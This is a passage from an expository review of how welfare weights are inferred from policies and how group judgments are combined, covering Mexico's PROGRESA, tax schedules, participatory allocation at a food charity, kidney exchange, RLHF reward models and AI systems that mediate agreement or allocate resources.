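| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

These figures are logarithms, so −0.174 multiplies the weight by about 0.84. Indigenous households ranked higher than otherwise similar households, but they also gained much more from the transfers, especially in consumption. With equal welfare weights and the same values on outcomes, the priority for indigenous households would have been 1.987 instead of 0.606. Their implied weight is below average because the actual ranking favoured them less than their gains alone would justify.

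With a = 1, the estimated value of a 1-unit rise in log consumption is 6.07. A non-indigenous household whose consumption would rise by 16%, about the average effect, therefore scores 1.90. An indigenous household with the same income, size and education would need a rise of about 23% to score as much.

Poorer, larger and less educated households received higher weights. Doubling a household's income lowers its weight by 12%, an extra member raises it by 11%, and the weight is roughly half as large if the household head finished middle school. The income figure understates the priority for the poor because the formula uses the logarithm of consumption, so an extra peso counts for more in a household that consumes less, even before any welfare weight applies.

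The indigenous result also depends on measuring consumption in logarithms. When Björkegren and colleagues used pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive, but only just distinguishable from zero, when they used eligibility instead of the full ranking. So there is good evidence that larger gains account for much of the priority given to indigenous households, but weaker evidence that the programme gave them a lower weight than others.

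### Overriding what households want

When households choose the outcomes themselves, the outcome value $b_j$ has a different meaning. It measures how much more the planner values the outcome than the household does. For example, a family that receives cash decides how much to spend on food, school or medicine. If the planner accepts the family's judgment, the planner values only the transfer, because the family has already balanced these uses and moving a few pesos from one to another adds no value.

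The estimate of 6.07 on log consumption is far from zero, and Björkegren and colleagues decisively reject the hypothesis that the programme deferred to households. On average, 55% of a transfer's implied value comes from providing it at all, 45% from its effect on consumption, and less than 1% from its effects on health and schooling.

This is strange for a programme that required school attendance and medical visits. One reason is that the transfers barely changed the average number of missed school days, so schooling could contribute little to the total. The estimated value on sick days is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, suggests that the designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children, and so directed money to families who would consume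 it rather than save it.

The way officials built the score suggests a simpler explanation. They classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then predicted that classification statistically from characteristics such as occupation and housing materials. Such a score is designed to identify poverty, not to predict who will gain most. If the households that looked poorest also tended to increase their consumption most, the model could assign a value to consumption gains even though that value played no part in the score's design.

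### Asking Mexicans directly

In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents which households should get priority and how society should value effects on children compared with how parents value them. The researchers describe the residents' answers as similar to PROGRESA's implied values. Most of the weights do match in direction, but they differ in size. Residents gave a household with an educated head only about 6% less weight, and their median weights on income and household size are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

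Residents also gave indigenous households about 7% more weight than others, whereas the original score implied about 16% less. The 2003 score nearly matches the residents on both ethnicity and income, although the survey took place twenty years later. Residents were willing to override parents, as the programme did, but they valued children's health and schooling much more than the original score implied.

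The researchers then calculated what would have happened if PROGRESA had used the residents' values to rank households. Indigenous households would have had far more priority (2.289 instead of 0.606), but the averages would have changed little, with consumption about 1.4% higher and missed school days down from 0.169 to 0.162 per child each month. More extreme values would produce odder rankings. For instance, planners who cared only about schooling would favour smaller and richer households.

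### Reading weights off a tax schedule

The older inverse-optimum method applies similar reasoning to taxes. Optimal tax theory usually derives the best tax schedule from a welfare function. The inverse method instead takes the actual schedule and finds the welfare weights that would make it the best one. This requires an estimate of how much people change their work when taxes change.

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, did this for France. In one version, they divided single people into a group without work and ten groups of workers ranked by earnings. People in the top group paid 98,670 francs more tax than those in the group below, and had 93,927 francs more left to spend. Suppose the government takes one more franc from everybody in the top group. Some of them will work less and drop into the group below, and the government will lose 98,670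 francs in tax for each one who does. The net revenue per person in the top group is

$$g = 1 - \mu \times \frac{98{,}670}{93{,}927}$$

where μ is the percentage by which the group shrinks when its extra spending money falls by 1%. If the existing tax is optimal, this net revenue must exactly balance the harm to the people who pay, so g is also their welfare weight. (The average weight is 1.)

Bourguignon and Spadaro tried two assumptions about labour supply with the same tax schedule. If people work on average 0.1% more when the reward for working rises by 1%, μ is about 0.55 and the top group's weight is 0.42. If they work 0.5% more, μ is about 2.7 and the weight is −1.84. A negative weight means that making the rich poorer would count as an improvement even if nobody else gained. Both assumptions are within the range of French estimates, which run from 0.1 or 0.2 for men to around 0.5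 for married women.

The response at which the weights at the top turn negative also depends on whether health-insurance contributions count as part of the redistributive system. In their main analysis of single workers, which uses hourly wages, it is around 0.35% if the contributions count and around 0.75% if they do not.

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, applied the method to all American income tax returns from 2012. Giving a dollar to people at the bottom of the income distribution costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to claim more of a tax credit for low earners. At the top, it costs about $0.65, because lower tax rates lead people to earn more and so pay more tax. With a dollar of public money, the government can therefore give either 87 cents to the poor or $1.54 to the rich. A government that is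 content with the tax schedule must value these two amounts equally, so its weight on the poor is 1.77 times its weight on the rich.

Hendren uses these weights as prices rather than as values. A project that gives the poor a dollar and costs the rich $1.50 redistributes more cheaply than the tax system does, since a dollar for the poor could otherwise become $1.77 for the rich. Someone can accept this comparison without approving of the tax schedule. (The tax weights that Capozza and Srinivasan compared with the public's are also weights that would make the schedule optimal.)

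Reading the inferred weights as the government's values leads to some strange conclusions. Hendren's main estimates rise again within the top 1%, which would mean that the government favours the very rich over the upper middle class. The rise comes from the shape of the income distribution, and it would disappear if the top 1% responded somewhat more strongly to taxes than the people just below them.

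### Do policies maximise anything?

Both methods assume that somebody chose the policy to get the best result by some standard. Bourguignon and Spadaro conclude that the French authorities either believed people respond little to taxes, put negative weight on the rich, or did not optimise at all. They consider the last two most likely, and note that real taxes may result from political pressure and practical constraints, such as the need to keep tax brackets few.

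Before each Dutch election, the major parties submit detailed tax and benefit plans to an official forecasting agency, which allows an unusually direct estimate of the welfare weights behind each party's proposals. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016) calculates the weights implied by four parties' plans for the 2002 election, from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD. The left-wing parties put somewhat more weight on the poor and less on the rich than the others did. But every party put more weight on middle incomes than on the poor, and all the weights were close to those implied by the existing system.

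Socialists and conservatives are unlikely to share nearly the same view of justice, or to both think a gain to a middle earner matters more than the same gain to somebody poor. Zoutman and colleagues suggest that the weights instead arise because parties compete for voters in the middle, avoid positions that would make it harder to form a coalition, and face vested interests that block reform. The draft also found slightly negative weights on the rich, but these are close to zero in the published version, *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017). Jacobs and colleagues call the results political weights, which seems a better name because they combine ideals with electoral strategy.

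Lockwood and Weinzierl raise a similar doubt in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, which applies the method to taxes from 1979 to 2010. They argue that the results either undermine the case for using such weights as a moral guide or challenge assumptions economists routinely make when evaluating welfare.

Björkegren and colleagues' method avoids some of these problems, because it measures benefits directly and covers more than income. But it has no separate term for mistaken beliefs. Suppose officials value two groups equally and think that a grant is worth 2 to each, so they rank the groups equally. If a trial later finds that it is worth 4 to the first group, the method will estimate that group's weight as half the other's. A law that forbids officials from treating the groups differently would produce the same result, even if every official wanted to favour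 the first group. The model allows for random errors in the ranking, so they do less harm, but it would count a systematic error as a preference.

Effects on other people can also distort the inferred weights. A vaccination programme might put nurses first because they could infect patients, and a researcher who measured only the benefit to nurses would infer too high a weight for them. In Mexico, households that received PROGRESA transfers shared some of the money with neighbours. If some kinds of household shared more than others, the priority given to those households might partly reflect benefits to their neighbours, but the trial could estimate only the average amount shared.

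Björkegren and colleagues reply that their method finds the values consistent with a policy, whether or not anybody held them. They compare it to an ordinary regression that omits some variables but still gives the best linear prediction from those it includes. On this view, a mistaken belief is a reason to carry out the audit. Officials who intended to treat two groups equally would learn that their ranking did not do so, and could change it. The method also doesn't require a single decision maker, so it can be applied to a negotiated policy. VoxDev adds that a local organisation could audit a proposed vaccine allocation and take the results to a public hearing without the government's permission.

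This is a good defence of the method as an audit, which compares a policy's effects with aims that people have stated separately, but a weaker defence of using the weights to infer a society's welfare function. The original PROGRESA score and the 2003 revision imply opposite weights on indigenous households. Neither score shows which weight, if any, Mexicans would endorse, so the researchers had to ask them.

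## Participatory systems that model stakeholders and combine their judgments

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. When a donor calls, a staff member picks a recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. In 2018, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because busy staff tended to pick recipients that were convenient or that they had used recently. The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest recipients, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving was justified to reach people in greater need.

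In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved with a charity where donations should go, built a model of each person's judgments, and had the models vote on each donation. Inferring values from the staff's past choices, as Björkegren and colleagues did with PROGRESA, would have reproduced habits the charity wanted to change.

### Building a model of each person

The participants were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who gave details had at least a bachelor's degree. The clients who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues had no contact details for them and thought the clients knew too little about how the food arrives, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Leaving the clients out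 is a serious gap if the aim is to learn what is best for everybody affected, since they have the most at stake.

From earlier interviews about fair allocation, the researchers chose eight features to describe each possible match: travel time, the number of clients the recipient serves, its clients' access to fresh food, the median income and poverty rate in their neighbourhood, the time since its last donation, its total donations over three months, and the type of food. Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients and said which should get the donation. The researchers then fitted a weight for each feature. If x and z list the features of two recipients and β lists a person's weights, the model predicts that the person picks x with probability

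$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When x scores one unit above z, the person picks x 84% of the time, and when the difference is two units, about 98%.

Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each feature. The 15 who finished every session then compared this rule with their fitted model, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rule.

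Each of the 14 participants tested answered 50 new comparisons. The fitted models predicted 83% of these answers on average, ranging from 56% to 94% across participants, and the points predicted 78% on average. One man kept his points even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he trusted his principles more than his answers to individual cases.

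### From rankings to a recommendation

For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m recipients, a model's first choice gets m − 1 points, its second choice gets m − 2, and its last gets nothing. A staff member sees the twelve recipients with the most points and how each group ranked them, then makes the final decision.

All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more say than others. Lee and colleagues averaged their proposals and split each group's share equally among its members:

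| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants gave the staff most of the say because the staff understand the whole operation. These weights on opinions are not welfare weights, since someone can think that a dispatcher's opinion should count for more than a pantry manager's without thinking that a gain to the dispatcher matters more than the same gain to the manager.

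The choice of voting rule can matter as much as these shares. For example, staff and donors might rank three pantries A, B, C, while the recipient organisations rank them C, B, A and the volunteers rank them B, C, A. Staff and donors hold 57 of the 100 votes, so A would win a vote that counted only first choices. Under Borda, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 114 points and B gets 119, so the food goes to B. If a second place were worth 0.45 of a first place instead of 0.5, A would win.

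Participants set the group shares, but the researchers chose Borda because it is simple and tolerates errors in the models. They explained it to five participants at a workshop and to others in interviews. Several liked it, and some called it democratic. But three had trouble thinking of any alternative, and one said, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". Their approval is therefore weak evidence that they would have chosen Borda over majority rule.

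### What changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its top recommendations with what the staff had actually done.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations across recipients | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
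| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

So the food would have gone to poorer areas and required less driving. The more even spread is less impressive, because choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. The index also counts donations per organisation. The participating organisations alone served from 20 to 500 clients a month, so equal numbers of donations would mean very unequal amounts of food per person.

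The simulation skipped recipients that were closed or couldn't take that type of food, but it covered only some of the constraints staff face. It also didn't compare the system with another voting rule or with a model built by the staff alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from involving the other groups and how much from applying any sensible formula consistently.

All the participants said that being consulted made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that the staff's models put little weight on poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. The staff, who had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, learned that some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time.

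These reactions came from interviews, before anyone had experienced the algorithm's decisions in practice. *WeBuildAI* lists a field deployment as the next step, along with tests in communities whose opinions are polarised. Those communities would be a harder test of Borda, because the Pittsburgh participants already agreed on the main principles. All the groups put distance among their top three factors and favoured recipients in greater need.

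### Virtual democracy

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, call this general approach virtual democracy. Researchers learn a model of each person from example decisions, predict their preferences in new cases, and combine the predictions with a voting rule. The group can then decide thousands of cases without its members voting on each one.

The idea goes back to Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The site had collected 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. A car can't consult a separate model of each person in a split second, so they averaged everyone's feature weights into one summary model beforehand.

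They then proved that the choice of voting rule no longer matters, provided the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Applied to the preferences that the summary model generates, any such rule selects that model's highest-scoring option, either outright or in a tie. Borda, first-past-the-post and many other rules meet these conditions.

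But averaging the models' weights already determines how people's judgments are combined. Suppose two voters each pick A over B 84% of the time, so their models score A one unit higher, and a third picks B 99.9% of the time, so that voter's model scores B three units higher. The summary model favours B, because (1 + 1 − 3)/3 is negative, although A would win two to one if the three models voted separately. Averaging the weights amounts to adding up the voters' fitted scores, as a utilitarian would with utilities, and it gives more influence to people who answer consistently.

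Using the Moral Machine data, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with the result of a Borda vote across the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This supports using the summary model as a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether voters would endorse how either method combines their judgments.

Each voter's model was also built from few answers, about 14 on average, even though it had 23 features. In a simulation with only ten features, 30 answers per voter reproduced the group's choice 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging over so many people to cancel out much of the noise from careless or uninformed answers.

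### Why Borda tolerates errors in the models

The food charity had only 23 models and didn't need split-second decisions, so it could keep the models separate. This meant the choice of voting rule mattered again. Kahng and colleagues looked for rules that usually give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings.

They assume that prediction errors follow the Mallows model. The probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to $\phi^{k}$, where k is the number of pairs of options it orders differently from the person's true ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. Small errors are therefore much more common than large ones. At φ = 0.25, two options adjacent in the true ranking are predicted in the wrong order 20% of the time.

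Suppose 100 people rank ten pantries. Sixty put A first and B second, and forty put B first and A last, so a majority prefers A to B. But about 12 of the sixty A supporters' models will swap A and B, while the models of the other forty will almost never do so, because A and B are far apart in their rankings. B therefore appears to win by 52 to 48. Any rule that follows majorities will get this pair wrong, and adding more voters in the same proportions makes the mistake more certain.

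Under Borda, swapping two adjacent options in a ranking changes each one's score by one point. In the true rankings, A has 540 points and B has 840, so a dozen swaps don't change the result. Kahng and colleagues prove that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals became rare as the gap in scores widened.

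The example also shows the limits of this argument. Borda ranked B first from the start, against the wishes of 60 of the 100 people, so a believer in majority rule would say that its stable answer is wrong. A rule that always sent the food to the same pantry would also be immune to prediction errors. Tolerance of errors is a good reason to choose Borda from among rules that people already find acceptable, but it doesn't show that a rule is acceptable.

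The proof also assumes that the models err independently. Some of the charity's staff favoured mid-sized recipients, but a model that gives a fixed weight to size can only favour large or small ones. If several people share a preference that the formula can't express, their models will all err in the same direction, and averaging won't cancel those errors. Unequal votes also make averaging less effective. With three staff models holding 46% of the vote, the 23 models average out independent errors about as well as 12 equally weighted ones would. Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 90%, but in the test on new comparisons, even the better of each person's two models averaged only 86%.

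Borda has another weakness that matters to a food charity, which is that removing losing options can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options and two equally common rankings, X, U, V, Y, W and Y, W, X, U, V. X wins with 6 points to Y's 5. If U and V are closed that day, Y beats X by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind. Their summary model avoids this because each option's score doesn't depend on what else is available. The food charity's algorithm keeps the models separate and drops recipients that are closed, so its choice could change in the same way.

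### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for a set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and there are often several. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgments to choose among them.

The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which characteristics of a patient should and should not count. Age came up most often, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its lead. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Another 289 people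 saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

In comparisons that included the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, respondents chose that patient 94% of the time. They chose the same patient with skin cancer in remission 76.8% of the time, a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank 56.1% of the time, and a heavy-drinking 30-year-old with cancer in remission 43.5% of the time.

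From these answers, Freedman and colleagues fitted one score per type of patient. If two patients have scores of 9 and 1, the model predicts that a randomly chosen respondent will prefer the first 90% of the time. This method has no individual models and no explicit vote, but it still applies a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues prove that scores fitted this way rank options in Borda order, where an option's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. In the kidney survey, those chances are the percentages above, so the statistical model ranked the patients by Borda score here too.

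Noothigattu and colleagues object that such scores measure agreement rather than value. If 90% of people prefer to save the younger patient, it doesn't follow that saving that patient is worth nine times as much, because they might all think it a close call. This would be a serious problem if the algorithm traded one patient against several others, but Freedman and colleagues use the scores only to break ties. In their simulations, the exact scores had little effect beyond the ranking they implied, but compared with having no priorities, using the scores significantly raised or lowered the chances of a match for patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

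The researchers themselves decided to put the number of transplants first, so their algorithm always prefers three transplants to two, whoever the patients are. Many people would agree with this priority, but the survey provides no evidence of that, because respondents only chose which of two patients should receive a single kidney. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say that real use would need doctors, policymakers and patients to help set the priorities.

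### How reliable are the judgments?

All these systems assume that people have fairly stable views that a model can learn. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking the same people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and they did so more often when they found the decision hard. No model can predict answers like these perfectly, so some of the errors made by the food charity's models may reflect participants' inconsistency.

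Answers that depend on the method are a worse problem than random changes, which average out as more answers are collected. When one of the charity's staff assigned points herself, she favoured recipients in poor areas. When she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about day-to-day operations and put more weight on travel time. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons, but the two methods had produced different policies, and collecting more comparisons would only have measured one of them more precisely.

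The process can also change people's views for the better. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large recipients and sometimes small ones. While writing down a rule, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, then checked this against new comparisons. Lee and colleagues designed the sessions to encourage this kind of reflection, whereas answering a handful of Moral Machine dilemmas gives visitors no chance for it.

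For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. The interviewees used shortcuts to simplify hard cases, changed their minds, and sometimes lacked confidence in their own decisions. A model with one fixed weight per feature cannot represent most of this. It ranks every option definitely, so a very hesitant view can get the same vote as a firm conviction.

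### Learning the combining rule as well

These projects learned what individuals think should happen, but the researchers chose the rule for combining the answers. No participatory system of this kind appears to have learned that rule from people too. It has also been hard to move away from researchers making such decisions. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote among components as one way to govern AI systems built from components that different people contribute. The developers emphasise that they have not implemented collective governance and ran the systems centrally themselves.

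A researcher could learn the voting rule by showing judges how the groups rank the options, as in the example with pantries A, B and C, and asking which option the group should choose. According to Pardeshi and colleagues, Procaccia and others established how many such examples are enough to learn a rule that awards points by position. Most of Ambuehl and Bernheim's spectators gave a second place more than half the value of a first. If the charity's stakeholders agreed, Borda would be close to their view but would favor compromises too little. With 380 recipients, the rule would have 378 unknown point values even after the researcher fixed those for first and last place, so the researcher would have to assume that the points follow a simple curve.

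The other approach is to learn a social welfare function from a judge's comparisons of utility vectors. Pardeshi and colleagues took their utilities from the food charity's models but simulated the judge. The models are an awkward source of utilities because a volunteer who favours a distant pantry in a poor area is expressing a view about who should get the food, and may personally be worse off for the longer drive. A power mean over these models' scores would therefore measure how satisfied people are with the decision in principle rather than how well off it leaves them. It would also still leave out the clients.

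To learn a welfare function, the charity would first have to find out how each allocation affects people, such as how much a meal matters to a client and how much an extra half hour of driving matters to a volunteer. It would then have to put these effects on a common scale and ask judges to compare the outcomes. The judges could be the same stakeholders, but they would probably disagree, and someone would then have to combine their welfare functions. An easier first step would be to run several rules on the 1,760 past donations, find the cases where they recommend different recipients, and ask the participants which recommendation they prefer.

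## AI systems trained on or tested against judgments of group outcomes

Companies that train language models also collect and combine people's judgments, but they rarely ask about outcomes for groups. An annotator usually reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses the choices of many annotators to fit a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. As with the scores for kidney patients, the fitting combines people's preferences roughly as a Borda vote would. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace each split among annotators with the majority's choice, so a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

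### What comparisons of responses can support

Even the exact split doesn't determine which response has the higher average utility. Suppose annotators pick response A over response B 60% of the time. Each of them might prefer A by 0.4 units of utility, which in the logistic model of noisy choice means picking A about 60% of the time. Or 80% of them might prefer A by 1.1 units while the other 20% prefer B by 5. The split would still be about 60 to 40, but B would have the higher average utility, by about 0.1 units.

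Halpern and colleagues report how much average utility this can lose in the worst case. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and let η measure how consistently annotators pick the response they prefer. If η is large and the developer drops the usual penalty for straying from the original model, ordinary training can end up with only about 1/η of the best achievable average. No method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee more than about 2/η of that average. These guarantees get worse as annotators become more consistent, because inconsistent answers suggest that a choice was close, while an annotator who never errs reveals only which response they prefer and not by how much. Nash learning from human feedback, which is named after Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to Nash welfare, achieves the 2/η guarantee.

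Inequality-averse criteria are harder still. The survey includes a choice between a response that gives everybody a utility of 2 and one that gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. Nash welfare favours the first response, but annotators split evenly, as they would if they were all indifferent between the two. Hiring more annotators would only make the estimate of 50% more precise.

Asking each annotator twice can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Someone with a preference of one unit picks their preferred response 73% of the time, so in a population divided between such people, an annotator's two answers agree about 61% of the time. If everyone is indifferent, they agree 50% of the time. In practice, people remember their first answer, so the second question should use a different pair. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator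 can identify the whole mix of preferences, under some assumptions about its structure. Asking for the best of three responses can also identify it. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

A developer who knows the mix of preferences could in principle optimise any welfare function. But Nash welfare depends on the zero point of each person's utility scale, and comparisons don't determine that point, so the developer has to assume one.

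The developer also has to choose the welfare function, because comparisons of this kind can at best recover the utilities. No annotator has said whether a utility of 2 for everybody is better than 3 for some and 1 for others, and learning that requires asking about the collective result.

### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system on people's votes about how to divide money. In each round of their game, one player, the head, receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players choose how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

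The researchers compared their system with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share, and the libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution with its growth. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed:

$$y_i = 1.6\,C \times \frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}$$

Here $c_i$ is player i's contribution, $e_i$ is the number of coins they started the round with, and C is the total contributed. Suppose the head puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, which the three rules divide as follows. The last column gives the percentage of players who voted for the AI's rule when it competed with each of these rules.

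| Rival rule | Head receives | Each other player receives | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

To train the system, Koster and colleagues built neural networks that imitated how people had played and voted in earlier games. The system then tried redistribution rules on these simulated players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes. Finally, 2,508 new people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

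The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. Its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when the initial inequality was greatest (47.4% of the vote). The researchers also trained 61 former players as designers for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 62.4% of players preferred the AI's rule.

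The winning rule is weak evidence of what the players considered fair, because they knew their own positions, and the best predictor of a vote was how much the fund had paid the voter relative to their initial coins. The simulated players voted on this basis alone. One extra coin is half of what a player with 2 coins starts with but a tenth of what the head starts with, so in a close vote it wins five times as much support when paid to the poorer player. The poorer players also outnumber the head by three to one. A system that maximises votes will therefore act as though poorer players had a higher welfare weight, even if no voter cares about equality.

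But the majority's self-interest didn't lead to taking everything from the head. The researchers trained another system on simulated players who maximised their own earnings rather than imitating people. Where players started with unequal amounts, its rule paid mostly the three poorer players, so the head soon stopped contributing and everybody lost. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of people to this one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority might have less reason to restrain itself in other settings, and suggest building in protections for minorities.

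*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, HCMD-zero, which needs no rival rules from researchers. It starts with a random rule, has people vote between two games played under it, trains a better rule on imitations of those voters, and repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. The method also helps with a problem in the original approach, where the simulated players had learned from people playing under other rules and might not have responded to the new one as people would. But Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers still have to decide whom to sample and how to aggregate those people's preferences.

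Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, dropped votes as the goal. Their system hands out resources from a shared pool, which lasts only if players give enough back. It tries to maximise the total that players keep, a utilitarian objective over money that the researchers chose. The system produced a total about 150% greater than the best of three simple rules. The Gini index was also lower, at just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4, because players who gave nothing back were excluded briefly rather than permanently. The researchers then wrote a simpler, explainable rule that performed about as well, and players liked it more. So popularity evidently depends on more than total earnings, perhaps on whether players can understand the rule. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network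 common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this work to networks of overlapping local pools, again to sustain cooperation and resources. These newer systems may be more useful for managing a shared resource, but they provide less evidence about people's values than the original did because they no longer learn their objective from people.

### Writing statements that a group can accept

Another group of systems applies a welfare function to opinions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK to write their views on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model drafted 16 possible consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each one. The system combined the predictions for each draft into a score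 using a power mean, then picked the draft with the highest score.

Because the power mean was a separate step, the researchers could change α without retraining. They compared drafts chosen to maximise the average, Nash welfare or the minimum. People's actual ratings showed no reliable difference in the expected direction. In the only statistically significant comparison, drafts chosen by the average did better for the least satisfied person than drafts chosen by the minimum.

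Bakker and colleagues suggest that the statements chosen by average score already appealed to dissenters, which left little for a more egalitarian function to improve. The reward model may be another reason. It was trained on each person's comparisons between statements, so adding a constant to all of one person's predicted scores would fit the data equally well. Suppose the predicted scores for two people are (3, 1) for one draft and (2, 1.5) for another. The first draft has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. Adding 5 to both of the second person's scores changes the pairs to (3, 6) and (2, 6.5), so the first draft now has the higher minimum too. The ranking by average does not change. Unlike the utilitarian version, the egalitarian and Nash versions therefore depended on a zero point that the training data did not determine.

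When the researchers secretly left some people's opinions out of the drafting, those people's agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than that of the people whose opinions were included. Choosing a draft by predicted average agreement also did somewhat better than taking a single draft without any selection. The null result therefore concerns only the choice among welfare functions, in groups of four or five, with drafts that were all attempts at consensus. The choice could still matter for a tax or a health budget, where one person's gain may be another's loss.

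*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known successor, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system drops the welfare function. It predicts how each person would rank the draft statements and combines the rankings with a voting rule whose result near-duplicates don't affect. A language model often writes the same statement in several slightly different ways, and a rule that counted only first choices would split supporters' votes among these versions. The group then ranks the leading statements itself, criticises the winner, and votes on revised versions.

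Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for each winning statement. After the critiques, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. This is good evidence that the system can write statements people endorse. But people can agree with a statement without being better off, so neither system's ratings measure the kind of welfare that a social welfare function combines. In both cases, the researchers also chose the rule for combining the ratings. Halpern and colleagues list more recent work on formal definitions of common ground, and on presenting a group with several statements that cover its range of views instead of a single compromise.

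### Language models as allocators

A language model can also be the judge. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Getting a task counted as welfare, as if it were a job. The score is one minus the Gini index of tasks received, multiplied by the number of successful answers per unit of cost. The researchers also tested some simple rules:

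| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Successes per unit of cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: recipients with the best record | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
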